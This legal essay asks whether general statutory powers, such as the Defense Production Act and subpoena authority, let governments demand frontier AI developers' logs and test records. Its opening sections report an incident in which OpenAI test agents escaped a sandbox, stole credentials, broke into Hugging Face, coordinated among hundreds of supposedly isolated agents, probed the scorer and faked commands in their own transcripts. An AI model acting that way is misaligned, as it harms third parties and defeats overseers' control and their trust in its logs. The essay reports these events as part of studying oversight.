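# Whether general statutory powers let governments inspect frontier AI developers' records

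## The records, the kinds of access and the legal question

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These companies keep detailed records of how they train a model, how it performs in tests and what it does once people use it, and governments increasingly want to see those records. Only a few legislatures have passed a specific statute, meaning a law that names AI models or their developers and sets out which records the state may obtain. Elsewhere, officials have to rely on a general power, meaning a power to obtain information that a legislature wrote in broad terms for another purpose, such as consumer protection or defence production.

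Whether a general power covers AI records is a question of public law. An agency is a government body, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, that carries out statutes (laws passed by a legislature) and has only the powers that statutes give it. Many agencies can issue a subpoena, a binding order to hand over documents or to testify. Lawyers call subpoenas and similar demands compulsory process. If a company in the United States refuses to comply, the agency must usually ask a court to enforce the demand, and the company risks punishment for contempt only if it then disobeys the judge. The judge will check, among other things, whether the agency has acted beyond its powers (*ultra vires*) by demanding something that no statute entitles it to. If it has, the judge will not enforce the demand, even if the information would be useful.

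### The Hugging Face incident

Several of the demands that officials made in 2026 stem from an incident that July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that takes many steps on a computer by itself, such as running commands or opening web pages.) OpenAI described the incident in a technical report that August. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws, in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. Starting on July 8, the agents used a previously unknown flaw in an internal software server to get out. They collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and between July 11 and 13 they worked their way into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

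Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI connected the break-in with its own test, and making that connection required both companies' records. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

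Hugging Face then published a long account of its side. OpenAI had by then offered seven bullet points, as Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. But a victim's logs cover only its own systems. Almost everything the public knows about what happened inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI's report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which were published on the same day. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, a similar group, work on its premises.

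The logs contained information that Hugging Face's records could hardly have included. They showed that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. METR concluded from the reasoning the models wrote as they worked that the attack was mainly meant to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

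It is harder to establish when OpenAI knew that something was wrong. According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software server as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reported that Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, called the decision to continue testing "reckless". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, attributes to the company the claim that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. OpenAI's report instead describes an internal alert on July 19, followed by a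 message from OpenAI to Hugging Face on July 20. METR did not look into the matter because the terms it had agreed with OpenAI excluded the company's own investigation. OpenAI holds the alert logs and staff messages from those weeks, which would probably settle when it knew.

### What a frontier developer records

**Training runs** leave behind the training data, the settings, a record of the computing power used and samples of what the model produced during training. Companies can search this material long afterwards. OpenAI searched the reasoning and outputs from millions of task attempts in past training and test runs for behaviour like that of July. Authors and publishers whose work is in the training data have an interest in these records, as do people whose personal details are in it.

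**Evaluation results** are the scores and transcripts of tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities such as hacking or help with weapons. Outside evaluators often design or run some of these tests, usually under confidentiality terms. A test loses much of its value once its contents leak.

**Agent action logs and reasoning traces** record each command an agent ran and the text in which the model worked out what to do next. Customers have an interest in these records because an agent working inside their systems logs what it finds there. Outsiders whose systems the agent touches have an interest for the same reason. Developers guard the traces as trade secrets. OpenAI, for example, let METR publish only thirty verbatim snippets of raw reasoning.

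Even an agency that obtained every log it asked for would find them hard to interpret. METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). It had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained commands faked by the agents they recorded, though METR found only small trials of the technique. Most transcripts were also missing some of the agent's activity.

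**User conversations** involve the widest range of outside interests. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla 2026) summarises a discussion of the subject among companies, academics and civil-society groups. An AI company may hold prompts, whole conversation histories and its inferences about the user, and people sometimes tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine. If the user has connected the tool to email or a browser, it may also have access to private messages, screenshots and passwords. Whether a government can obtain any of this depends first on whether the company keeps it and can link it to a person. Police may also start with a prompt and try to identify the user, as in one US child-safety case where investigators tried to identify a ChatGPT user from prompts the user had shared with an undercover officer.

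**Incident reports** and **security records** overlap. They include internal accounts of what went wrong, alerts, access lists and notes on unrepaired flaws. Victims may not want to be named, software makers want time to fix flaws, and a full set of security records would help attackers. Public versions can leave out a lot. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher figure than the company had published.

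**Model weights** are the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who stole a copy would have the product itself. That would hurt the developer and possibly everyone else. Investigators may not need a copy if they can query the model where it is already hosted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and to analyse their training data.

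### The kinds of access

Officials can come at any of these records in several ways. In rough order of intrusiveness they are:

| Kind of access | What the developer must do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Reply in its own words | The documents behind the replies |
| Producing documents | Hand over existing records that fit a description | An explanation of them, and any record the company never made |
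| Sworn testimony | Send people to answer under oath, with penalties for lying | Any assurance that the records will still exist next year |
| Duty to keep records | Create certain records and store them for a set period | A right for officials to read them |
| Periodic reporting | Send set information at intervals, without a fresh demand | The raw material behind the reports |
| Entry and inspection | Let officials in to look at records and systems for themselves | Whatever happens after they leave |
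| Live access | Give officials a standing connection to logs or systems | Control: a right to watch a training run is not a right to stop it |

The table's order is only rough, since an afternoon of testimony may trouble a company less than a demand for ten million pages. The main things that change down the table are who selects the material and whether the company can object before officials see it. When an agency demands documents, the company's own staff do the searching and its lawyers can contest the demand first. With live access, the company has little chance to object before officials see the material.

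A power to do one of these things does not necessarily include the next, and legislatures often grant them separately. Even broad wording can leave a gap. Section 705 of the US Defense Production Act authorises the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which his successor revoked, relied on that Act to require AI developers to report "on an ongoing basis". The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* treats this use of the Act as unusual. Earlier surveys under the section had covered an industry at a single point in time.

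METR's investigation shows how much the exact kind of access matters. Its team spent six days on OpenAI's premises, read unredacted transcripts and talked at length with nine OpenAI researchers, none of them under oath. That resembles an inspection, but the team could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for each dataset. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, it added 1,196 from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board, after which METR considerably expanded and revised its findings. The team could not run the model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. OpenAI also set the dates in scope, added one of the seven agreed questions and could redact anything not already public.

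METR praised the company's openness and wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It stood by its findings but admitted that fear of discouraging future invitations from developers had influenced some of its judgment calls in drafting. An evaluator that depends on invitations would probably find that pressure hard to avoid.

Public officials started with requests that were not legally binding. In a letter of September 9, Hawley asked OpenAI 16 questions and requested answers and documents by October 1, but a senator's letter does not bind a company as a subpoena does. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models, which was not binding either.

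California's attorney general used compulsory process, serving OpenAI with a subpoena in late September. In its complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state says OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, and no court has yet tested the state's allegations. The Federal Trade Commission also sent binding demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

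### Three legal questions and four example demands

"Can the government see the logs?" is therefore too coarse a question for a court to answer. It breaks into three:

1. Does a power exist? Some statute must let this body demand information from this kind of company for this purpose. The power may be express, or it may be implied authority, which a court or agency infers from the statute's words, purpose or duties.
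2. Does the power reach this record by this means? An agency that can plainly subpoena a company's test results may have no right to its model weights, or to a live feed of anything.
3. Does some right or other statute block the demand? Users' privacy, the company's trade secrets and the confidentiality of legal advice are the likeliest obstacles.

The remedy for a failed demand depends on why it failed. If the agency's power is missing or too narrow, or another statute stands in the way, the legislature can change the law. But if a constitutional right blocks the demand, as can happen in the United States, an ordinary statute will not fix the problem, and the agency has to ask for less or ask differently.

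Four example demands, all hypothetical, give a general power something definite to succeed or fail on:

- The **incident demand**: the logs of the AI agents involved in one known intrusion, over ten days.
- The **evaluation demand**: all dangerous-capability test results for one unreleased model.
- The **conversation demand**: three months of users' conversations with a chatbot, no user being under suspicion.
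- The **continuous demand**: standing live access to training and deployment logs, with no suspected breach.

The incident demand is the closest to ordinary investigative work, since it concerns a single event and files that already exist. The evaluation demand fits less easily within a consumer-protection agency's powers, because no consumer has yet used the model. An agency may have ample power to make the conversation demand, but the demand is difficult because the files contain the words of thousands or millions of people who have no part in the dispute. The continuous demand has no triggering event and no end date, and a company would have to build a connection to meet it rather than search its existing files.

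## When courts read an unstated power into a statute

Officials who want a company's records may rely on an express, general or implied power. An express power names what officials may do, such as enter a factory or copy its accounts. A general power is also written into the statute, but in words broad enough for people to disagree about what they cover. A court infers an implied power from the rest of the statute when no particular words grant it.

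Section 114 of the US Clean Air Act gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) both specific and general powers. It expressly lets inspectors enter premises and lets the agency make a factory install monitoring equipment. It also gives the agency a general power to require any other information it may reasonably need. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the EPA also had implied authority to photograph a factory from an aeroplane, although the section does not mention photography.

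General powers and implied authority are easy to confuse. An agency might want live access to training logs under a statute that covers "information". It can argue that a live feed is information in the ordinary sense of the word, or it can concede that the word doesn't cover a live feed and argue that the legislature must have meant to allow live access anyway. Lawyers tend to blend the two arguments, and judges don't always separate them.

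### The argument for implied authority

Suppose a statute tells an agency to protect the public from dangerous software and contains nothing about documents. The agency's lawyers could argue as follows:

1. The legislature gave the agency a task.
2. The agency cannot do the task without certain records.
3. A legislature that wants a task done also wants the agency to have the means of doing it.
4. The agency therefore has the power to obtain the records.

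The idea dates back at least to the Digest, a sixth-century compilation of Roman law, which includes a maxim that someone who receives jurisdiction also receives the powers without which he could not exercise it. But a company could challenge the argument on many grounds.

A court deciding whether to imply a power can start with the agency's task, but it may not accept the agency's own description, which tends to be broad. In *Harriman v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1908), the commission that regulated American railways had opened an inquiry into railway mergers on its own initiative. It questioned E. H. Harriman, who ran the Union Pacific, about his share dealings, and he refused to answer some questions. The commission argued that its duties included recommending new laws to Congress, so it could compel testimony on anything that might help it do so. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes,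 writing for the majority, rejected this argument. He read the statute as letting the commission compel testimony only on matters that could have been the subject of a complaint under the existing law. He would not believe that Congress had gone further without "explicit and unmistakable words".

An agency that demanded AI test results to work out what rules the industry needs would be in much the same position as the railway commission. The incident demand is safer, provided the intrusion might have broken a law the agency enforces.

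An agency can most easily show that it needs the records after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, when much of the evidence was in OpenAI's files. Need is harder to show for the conversation demand, since an agency worried about a chatbot can often test it directly. A developer could also argue that compulsion is unnecessary while it is willing to cooperate, as OpenAI did when it invited METR onto its premises. That argument is weaker once the company has refused or has supplied only records that suit it.

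A judge may refuse investigators a power even after accepting that they need it. In December 1976, an American trial judge considered a request to bug a business. According to the appeal opinion on OpenJurist, he agreed that a bug was the investigators' only remaining option and that they could install it only by entering secretly, but he denied the request because the government had not shown a compelling interest in breaking in.

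The argument is probably weakest in assuming that a legislature wants its agency to have whatever the task requires. Legislatures also want other things, including privacy, low costs and limits on officials, and they often pass a statute only because it does less than its keenest supporters wanted. As the Supreme Court put it in *Rodriguez v. United States* (1987), a sentencing case, "no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs". If lawmakers left out a power to demand documents in order to get the bill passed, a court that adds the power undoes that compromise.

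Justice Holmes was reluctant to infer a sweeping power to inspect records even where Congress had used broad words. In *Federal Trade Commission v. American Tobacco* (1924), the statute gave the commission a right to copy "any documentary evidence" of a company under investigation. The commission demanded all the letters and telegrams that two tobacco companies had exchanged with their wholesale customers during 1921. Holmes held for a unanimous court that the right covered only documents that were evidence, so the commission had to give some ground for thinking that the letters contained evidence. He refused to believe, without the most explicit statutory language, that Congress had authorised "fishing expeditions into private papers".

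The Court has since given agencies far more room to investigate. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), it accepted that an agency may investigate just because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. *American Tobacco* is therefore a poor guide to how much suspicion an agency needs today. It still shows that broad wording doesn't settle a dispute by itself, which is especially relevant to demands like the conversation demand that, as in *American Tobacco*, seek everyone's correspondence over a fixed period.

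### What *Dow Chemical* does and does not support

The best American authority for implied investigative powers is *Dow Chemical*, but it is more limited than it first appears. The EPA had inspected power plants at Dow's 2,000-acre site in Michigan with the company's consent. When Dow refused a second visit, the agency hired a commercial photographer to fly over the site with a mapping camera instead of applying for a warrant.

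Dow sued, and the trial judge ruled that the flight was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution and that section 114 did not authorise it, according to the summary in Environmental Law Reporter's *Dow Chem. Co. v. United States ex rel. Gorsuch* (1982). An appeals court reversed both rulings, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Dow Chem. Co. v. United States ex rel. Burford* (1984). Dow's lawyer complained to the U.S. Supreme Court that the appeals court had reasoned backwards, conceding that section 114 did not explicitly authorise aerial photography but upholding the flight because the Act did not impliedly forbid it.

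The central question in many disputes about implied authority is whether an agency may do anything its statute doesn't forbid, or only what the statute permits. When the statute doesn't mention a power, the first rule favours the agency and the second favours the company.

The justices divided five to four on the Fourth Amendment but agreed unanimously that the EPA had acted within the statute. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress need not list every technique an agency may use, and that enforcement authority generally includes the usual methods of investigation. He did not require the EPA to show that it had no other way of checking Dow's emissions. On that point, *Dow Chemical* allows agencies more than the four-step argument does, since a method could qualify by being useful.

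But Burger tied his conclusion to methods of observation "commonly available to the public at large". Anyone with an aeroplane and a camera could have taken the same pictures. The equivalent for AI would be an inspector who tests a chatbot through an ordinary customer account or reads what the developer has published. Each of the four example demands instead requires the company to open files that the public cannot see, and Dow's own files were never at issue. An agency with no compulsory process would extend the case well beyond its facts if it relied on it to demand logs.

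Section 114 also makes it harder to read the continuous demand into a general statute, because Congress provided explicitly for monitoring and reporting when it wanted them from factories.

### Three courts and one listening device

Courts in three countries have answered almost the same question about implied authority, which is whether the police may break into a building to install a hidden listening device when a statute lets a judge authorise the device's use but contains nothing about entry.

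The first of the three rulings was *Dalia v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1979. A judge had approved a bug in Lawrence Dalia's office under Title III, the federal wiretapping law of 1968. According to the Court, agents secretly entered the office that night and spent three hours installing the bug in the ceiling. The order had not mentioned a break-in. The law review note *Constitutional Law* identifies two separate conclusions that the Court reached about the statute. Congress had given courts the power to approve secret entry, and an order for a bug implicitly authorized agents to enter and install it. The majority reasoned that when members of Congress passed the law, they knew how investigators planted bugs.

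Two other appeals courts had been more cautious and required a judge to approve the entry specifically, according to Counsel Stack's *United States v. Lawrence Dalia*, the appeal ruling in the same case. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in the Supreme Court, thought that his colleagues were making a habit of reading implied powers into statutes. He pointed to their 1977 ruling in *United States v. New York Telephone*, which upheld an order for a telephone company to help the government record the numbers a customer dialled, although no statute had explicitly authorised that order either. Of these cases, *New York Telephone* is the closest to a demand on an AI company, because the government wanted a business to assist it.

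The Supreme Court of Canada reasoned similarly in *Lyons v. The Queen* (1984). The Canadian Criminal Code let a judge authorise interceptions by a device, and the majority inferred that Parliament must also have accepted the entry needed to install one. Justice Brian Dickson, dissenting, would have required plain words before letting the police trespass in a home.

The High Court of Australia reached the opposite result in *Coco v. The Queen* (1994). Queensland's privacy statute let a judge approve listening devices, and police had entered Coco's business premises to install some. The High Court held that the statute did not let the judge authorise a trespass. Under the leading judgment, a court needs "unmistakable and unambiguous language" before it finds that Parliament meant to interfere with fundamental rights (quoted in O'Grady 2014, *Coco v R*). The decision overturned the Queensland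 appeal court's ruling (Queensland Judgments).

The countries' constitutions might explain why American and Australian courts differ, but they don't explain Canada. American judges can read a surveillance statute generously because the Fourth Amendment gives suspects separate protection. Australia has no national bill of rights, so its courts have to protect suspects more through interpretation. In Canada, the police won *Lyons* even though the events took place before the Charter of Rights and Freedoms came into force in 1982.

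The courts' different tests for a "necessary" power explain more of their disagreement. The American and Canadian majorities considered how lawmakers would have expected the police to use a bug, and most bugs require somebody to go inside. The Australian judges considered whether the provision would be useless without a right to break in. It would still have been useful, since somebody with permission to be in the room could carry a device, for example. *Fundamental Rights and Necessary Implication* (Meagher, 2023) explains that *Coco* allowed an implied interference with rights where the provision would otherwise be "inoperative or meaningless". In a passage the paper quotes, the judges added that general words would very rarely meet this condition, since they almost always have some effect without the interference.

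A developer would much prefer the Australian test. A power to require "information" is useful even without a permanent connection to a company's logs, so a court applying *Coco* would be unlikely to imply a power to demand one. An agency would have a better chance under the *Dalia* approach, but it would have to show that the legislature understood live access to be a normal way of exercising the power, which is difficult if the statute was written before such connections existed. In all three cases, the police had a judge's prior approval for the surveillance, whereas an agency normally issues a demand on its own authority and goes to court only if the company refuses.

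Australian courts have continued to distinguish between a power and an unusual way of using it. According to LEAP, a New South Wales court held in 2007 that a general search-warrant statute did not allow police to search secretly. But Meagher argues that recent High Court decisions have loosened the strict *Coco* test. They give more weight to a statute's context and purpose, and no longer require that the provision would be meaningless without the implied power.

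Two cases from 2013 show how closely judges can divide on these arguments. In *X7 v. Australian Crime Commission*, Australia's High Court held by three to two that general powers of compulsory questioning did not let examiners ask an accused man about the charges against him. A few months later, in *Lee v. New South Wales Crime Commission*, a larger bench ruled the other way, four to three, on a similar power in another statute. The results differed partly because the statute was different and partly because the bench had changed. A lawyer advising an Australian regulator on AI records would find it hard to predict either outcome with confidence.

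### The principle of legality

*Coco* applied a clear-statement rule, under which courts will not find certain kinds of power in a statute unless its words plainly grant them. Lawyers in Britain and Australia call their rule the principle of legality. Lord Hoffmann gave the usual justification in *R v. Home Secretary, ex parte Simms* (1999). He reasoned that Parliament should have to override a basic right openly and face the political consequences. When a statute uses only general words, there is too great a risk that lawmakers passed it without noticing what those words could allow.

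The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this to a demand for documents in the 2002 *Morgan Grenfell* case. The bank had devised a tax-saving arrangement, and a tax inspector wanted to see the legal advice it had received about whether the arrangement would work. The Taxes Management Act 1970 let an inspector demand documents that might be relevant to a person's tax liability, and the advice fitted that description. But the advice was also covered by legal professional privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and their clients confidential. The Act protected privileged papers held by a lawyer but contained no such exception for papers held by the client.

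The lower courts sided with the inspector. They could reason that Parliament had dealt with privilege in one place and so had deliberately left it out of the other. The Lords unanimously disagreed. They treated privilege as a fundamental right and found that neither the broad words about relevant documents nor the partial exception was clear enough to remove it.

Lord Hobhouse also distinguished reasonable implications from necessary ones. An implication is reasonable if Parliament would probably have included the power had it thought about the matter. It is necessary only if the power follows from the words Parliament used, as a matter of "express language and logic". Only a necessary implication can displace a fundamental right. The four-step argument for implied authority normally establishes only a reasonable implication, because it starts from what a sensible legislature would want.

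The rule strongly protects some AI records, but only a fairly narrow set. A British regulator with a general power to demand information probably couldn't obtain the legal advice a developer received after an intrusion. But the agents' logs existed before any lawyer became involved, and a company can't make them privileged by sending its lawyers a copy. Courts also don't usually treat ordinary commercial secrecy as a fundamental right, so *Morgan Grenfell* gives much less protection to test results and trade secrets. Users' conversations fall somewhere in between, since the privacy at stake belongs to people outside the company.

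### American courts and large claims of power

The leading American clear-statement rule in recent disputes about agencies applies instead to claims of unusually important power, even if no individual right is at stake. It developed alongside a change in how much weight judges give to agencies' own views of the law.

Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a court that found a statute ambiguous would accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable. This gave agencies a large advantage in arguments about implied powers, which usually start from an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute about monitoring. A fisheries statute let the government place observers on fishing boats to collect data, and officials had decided that herring boats should pay the observers' wages, although the statute did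 not address payment for those boats. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, and sent the dispute back to the lower courts.

Courts can still give weight to an agency's views in two situations. Congress can expressly leave a decision to the agency's discretion, and judges may find the agency's interpretation persuasive, particularly if the agency adopted it early and has kept to it. The second is unlikely to help an agency that has only recently interpreted a decades-old statute to cover AI logs. *Dow Chemical* is less vulnerable to *Loper Bright* than it might seem, because the justices in *Dow Chemical* relied on their own reading of section 114.

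Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set pollution limits for power stations based on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015, the agency interpreted that "system" to include shifting electricity production from coal to gas and renewable sources. The words could bear this meaning, but the Court required clearer authorisation, partly because the EPA had previously used the section mainly to make individual plants run more cleanly and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass comparable schemes.

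In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not authorise tariffs. The Act lets a president "regulate . . . importation" once he has declared an emergency over a foreign threat. President Trump had used those words to impose tariffs on imports from all trading partners, and the government had collected more than $200 billion from importers, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

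All six justices in the majority agreed on reasons that had little to do with the doctrine. The Act lists nine things a president may do and contains no reference to tariffs or duties. When Congress grants a power to impose tariffs, it normally uses such terms and sets limits. The government could not find any other statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax, and no president had used the Act to impose tariffs in half a century.

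The government also argued that a president who may block imports altogether must be able to take the milder step of imposing tariffs. The Court answered that a tariff differs in kind from the listed powers and is not simply a weaker version of them. Agencies often argue in the same way that if they can ban a product, they can ask to see its test results. After *Learning Resources*, they would be unwise to rely on that argument, because a power to inspect something also differs in kind from a power to stop it.

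The majority divided over whether it also needed the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied the doctrine, while Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary methods of interpretation were enough. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) examined this division on the day of the decision. The Regulatory Review concluded that the doctrine now looks more tenuous.

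That may be too strong. The three dissenters had all supported the doctrine in earlier cases and disagreed about its use here, partly because tariffs affect foreign affairs. As Gorsuch pointed out, Kagan's group also relied on several of the same clues, such as the novelty of the claim. But the basic questions remain open. Venable (2026) lists two of them: what counts as vast significance, and whether the doctrine is a clear-statement rule or one aid to interpretation among others.

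### Is a demand for information a major question?

The Supreme Court has not decided whether the doctrine applies to demands for information, but there is a good case that it doesn't. The examples in Roberts's opinion involve orders to change conduct or very large transfers of money: the move away from coal, a vaccine mandate for 84 million people and the cancellation of $430 billion of student debt. A developer that hands over its logs can keep training and selling models as before. Complying is also likely to cost far less than the billions of dollars at stake in the decided cases, even if lawyers' and engineers' pay is added to the $400,000 of computing credits that METR used.

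Agencies have also demanded documents for well over a century, so the power is not newly discovered. Congress often grants it explicitly. The emergency statute in *Learning Resources* did not mention tariffs, but the first verb in its list of powers is "investigate." Whether that verb applies to a particular AI company is a separate question.

The opposite case begins with Gorsuch's concurrence, which traces the demand for clear authority back to *Entick v. Carrington* (1765). In that case, an English court condemned the seizure of an author's papers during an investigation for seditious libel. According to one report of the judgment, the law should be "clear in proportion as the power is exorbitant". The case concerned the state reading private documents and involved no rule of conduct. Gorsuch wrote only for himself, but Holmes, writing for the Court in *Harriman*, took a similar attitude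 to compelled testimony.

A demand for information can also affect conduct indirectly. If officials watch every training run as it happens, the company may start seeking their approval before it does anything unusual. This would give the government some of the influence of a licensing system without a statute that creates one. The Institute for Law & AI considered in its survey whether existing powers could support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models, and its short answer was "no". A developer facing the continuous demand would argue in court that the demand amounted to much the same thing as such a system. The developer would probably also cite the AI bills that Congress has considered and not passed, since a similar history counted against the EPA in *West Virginia*.

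Businesses have already tried this argument against disclosure rules. In 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, adopted rules requiring companies to report climate risks. Opponents claimed that the agency was using investor disclosure as a pretext for taking on a major question. The commission stopped defending the rules in March 2025, before the appeals court had ruled on the claim. The rules would have made companies publish information, which is more intrusive in one respect than reporting it confidentially to an agency.

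A demand's size and duration probably matter more than whether the agency calls it a request for information. The incident demand covers ten days of files about one event, which would be a strange thing to call a question of vast significance. The evaluation demand concerns a single model, though it may become more politically important if the results determine whether the public can ever use that model. A court could see the conversation demand as more significant because of the number of people involved, but those people's privacy rights would be a more direct ground for objecting. The continuous demand is the most vulnerable of the four because it is new, has no end date, and would change the relationship between the government and an entire industry.

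The result might also depend on how the government justified its demand. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's dissent in *Learning Resources*, which Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined, would have exempted foreign affairs from the doctrine. Roberts rejected that exemption for tariffs, largely because the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress alone. He accepted that Congress may well intend to give a president more flexibility in other matters of foreign affairs or national security. A president who sought AI records on defence grounds might therefore win votes from the dissenters, and perhaps from some of the justices who ruled against the tariffs. A consumer-protection agency that made the same demand would have a harder time.

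## The Defense Production Act's power to obtain information

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could turn American industry towards military production. Three of its original seven titles remain in force. Title I lets the president make companies put certain government orders ahead of other work. Title III lets him pay for new production through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and general provisions, including section 705, which lets him demand information. The Biden administration used section 705 in 2024 to make AI companies report on the models they were training.

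### What section 705 allows

The U.S. Code section titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* applies to "any person", so the recipient of a demand need not be a defence contractor or a suspect. The government could send a demand to OpenAI, a cloud company that rents computers to it, or one of OpenAI's engineers.

The President may obtain information, require reports and record-keeping, inspect records, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. These powers cover every kind of access set out earlier except live access. The words "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", which the government might cite to fill that gap, describe how the President imposes a demand and don't add to what he can demand. The government would have a better argument that a standing connection is a long inspection of "property", but that would still stretch the word, which appears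 alongside "books" and "premises".

The main limit is purpose, since the information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the Act. The discretion helps the government, because *Loper Bright* left room for Congress to expressly delegate a decision to the executive. But a judge would still decide what counts as administering the Act. A developer would argue that the government, like the railway commission in *Harriman*, was asking questions that went beyond the purpose of its power.

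In 2003, Congress added a sentence stating explicitly that the power includes obtaining information for "industry studies" of whether American industry can support the national defence. These studies no longer have to be tied to a particular contract or subsidy.

Section 705 also tells the President to issue regulations that set two preconditions for using the power. A "competent authority" must have defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must have made sure that no federal "or other responsible agency" already has adequate data. An agency running an ordinary survey can meet both with a little paperwork. The second could matter more for AI, because the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some models by agreement with their developers. A company could argue that the government already has the results it wants. The government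 would probably reply that a few agreed tests are no substitute for all of the company's own findings.

The government enforces a section 705 subpoena through a federal district court, as agencies do with other subpoenas. Section 706 allows injunctions against other violations, which would include ignoring a reporting regulation. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A general sentencing statute can raise the maximum fine for a company to $200,000, still a trivial sum for a frontier developer. The court order and the risk of prison for executives are more serious threats.

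The Act gives companies some protection. They can keep original records where they are if they supply a sworn copy or agree with the government on what the records contain. Witnesses may bring a lawyer and make their own record of their testimony. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose the company's information unless the President finds that withholding it would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer.

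The section is less clear about how far confidentiality restricts sharing within the government. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, a paragraph that Congress struck out in 1992 had barred the disclosure of certain old price-control records "either to the public or to another Federal agency". The surviving text refers only to information being "published or disclosed". The section doesn't settle whether, for example, the Federal Trade Commission could read test results that a developer gave to the Commerce Department.

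### Executive Order 14110 and the reporting rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing, or showed that they intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order invoked the Defense Production Act without naming a section. The Institute for Law & AI concluded from the order's wording and later official statements that the relevant power was section 705.

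On January 26, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and industrial surveys for the Commerce Department, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. That September it proposed a rule that would have made the one-off survey a regular requirement. BIS confirmed in its notice in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, that it was relying on section 705.

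Training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have triggered the duty. BIS thought this threshold exceeded the computing used for all or virtually all models then in use. Acquiring or building a large computing cluster would also have triggered it. BIS defined such a cluster as one with connections faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity for AI training above 10²⁰ operations per second. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data would have had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, under a separate survey.

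A company above a threshold would have had to email BIS every quarter to declare its current activities and its plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete reply and seven days to clarify anything BIS found unclear. Once a company had reported an activity, it would have had to confirm for each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to declare before it could stop reporting.

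The questions had to cover four topics:

- training activities, and the measures protecting them from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
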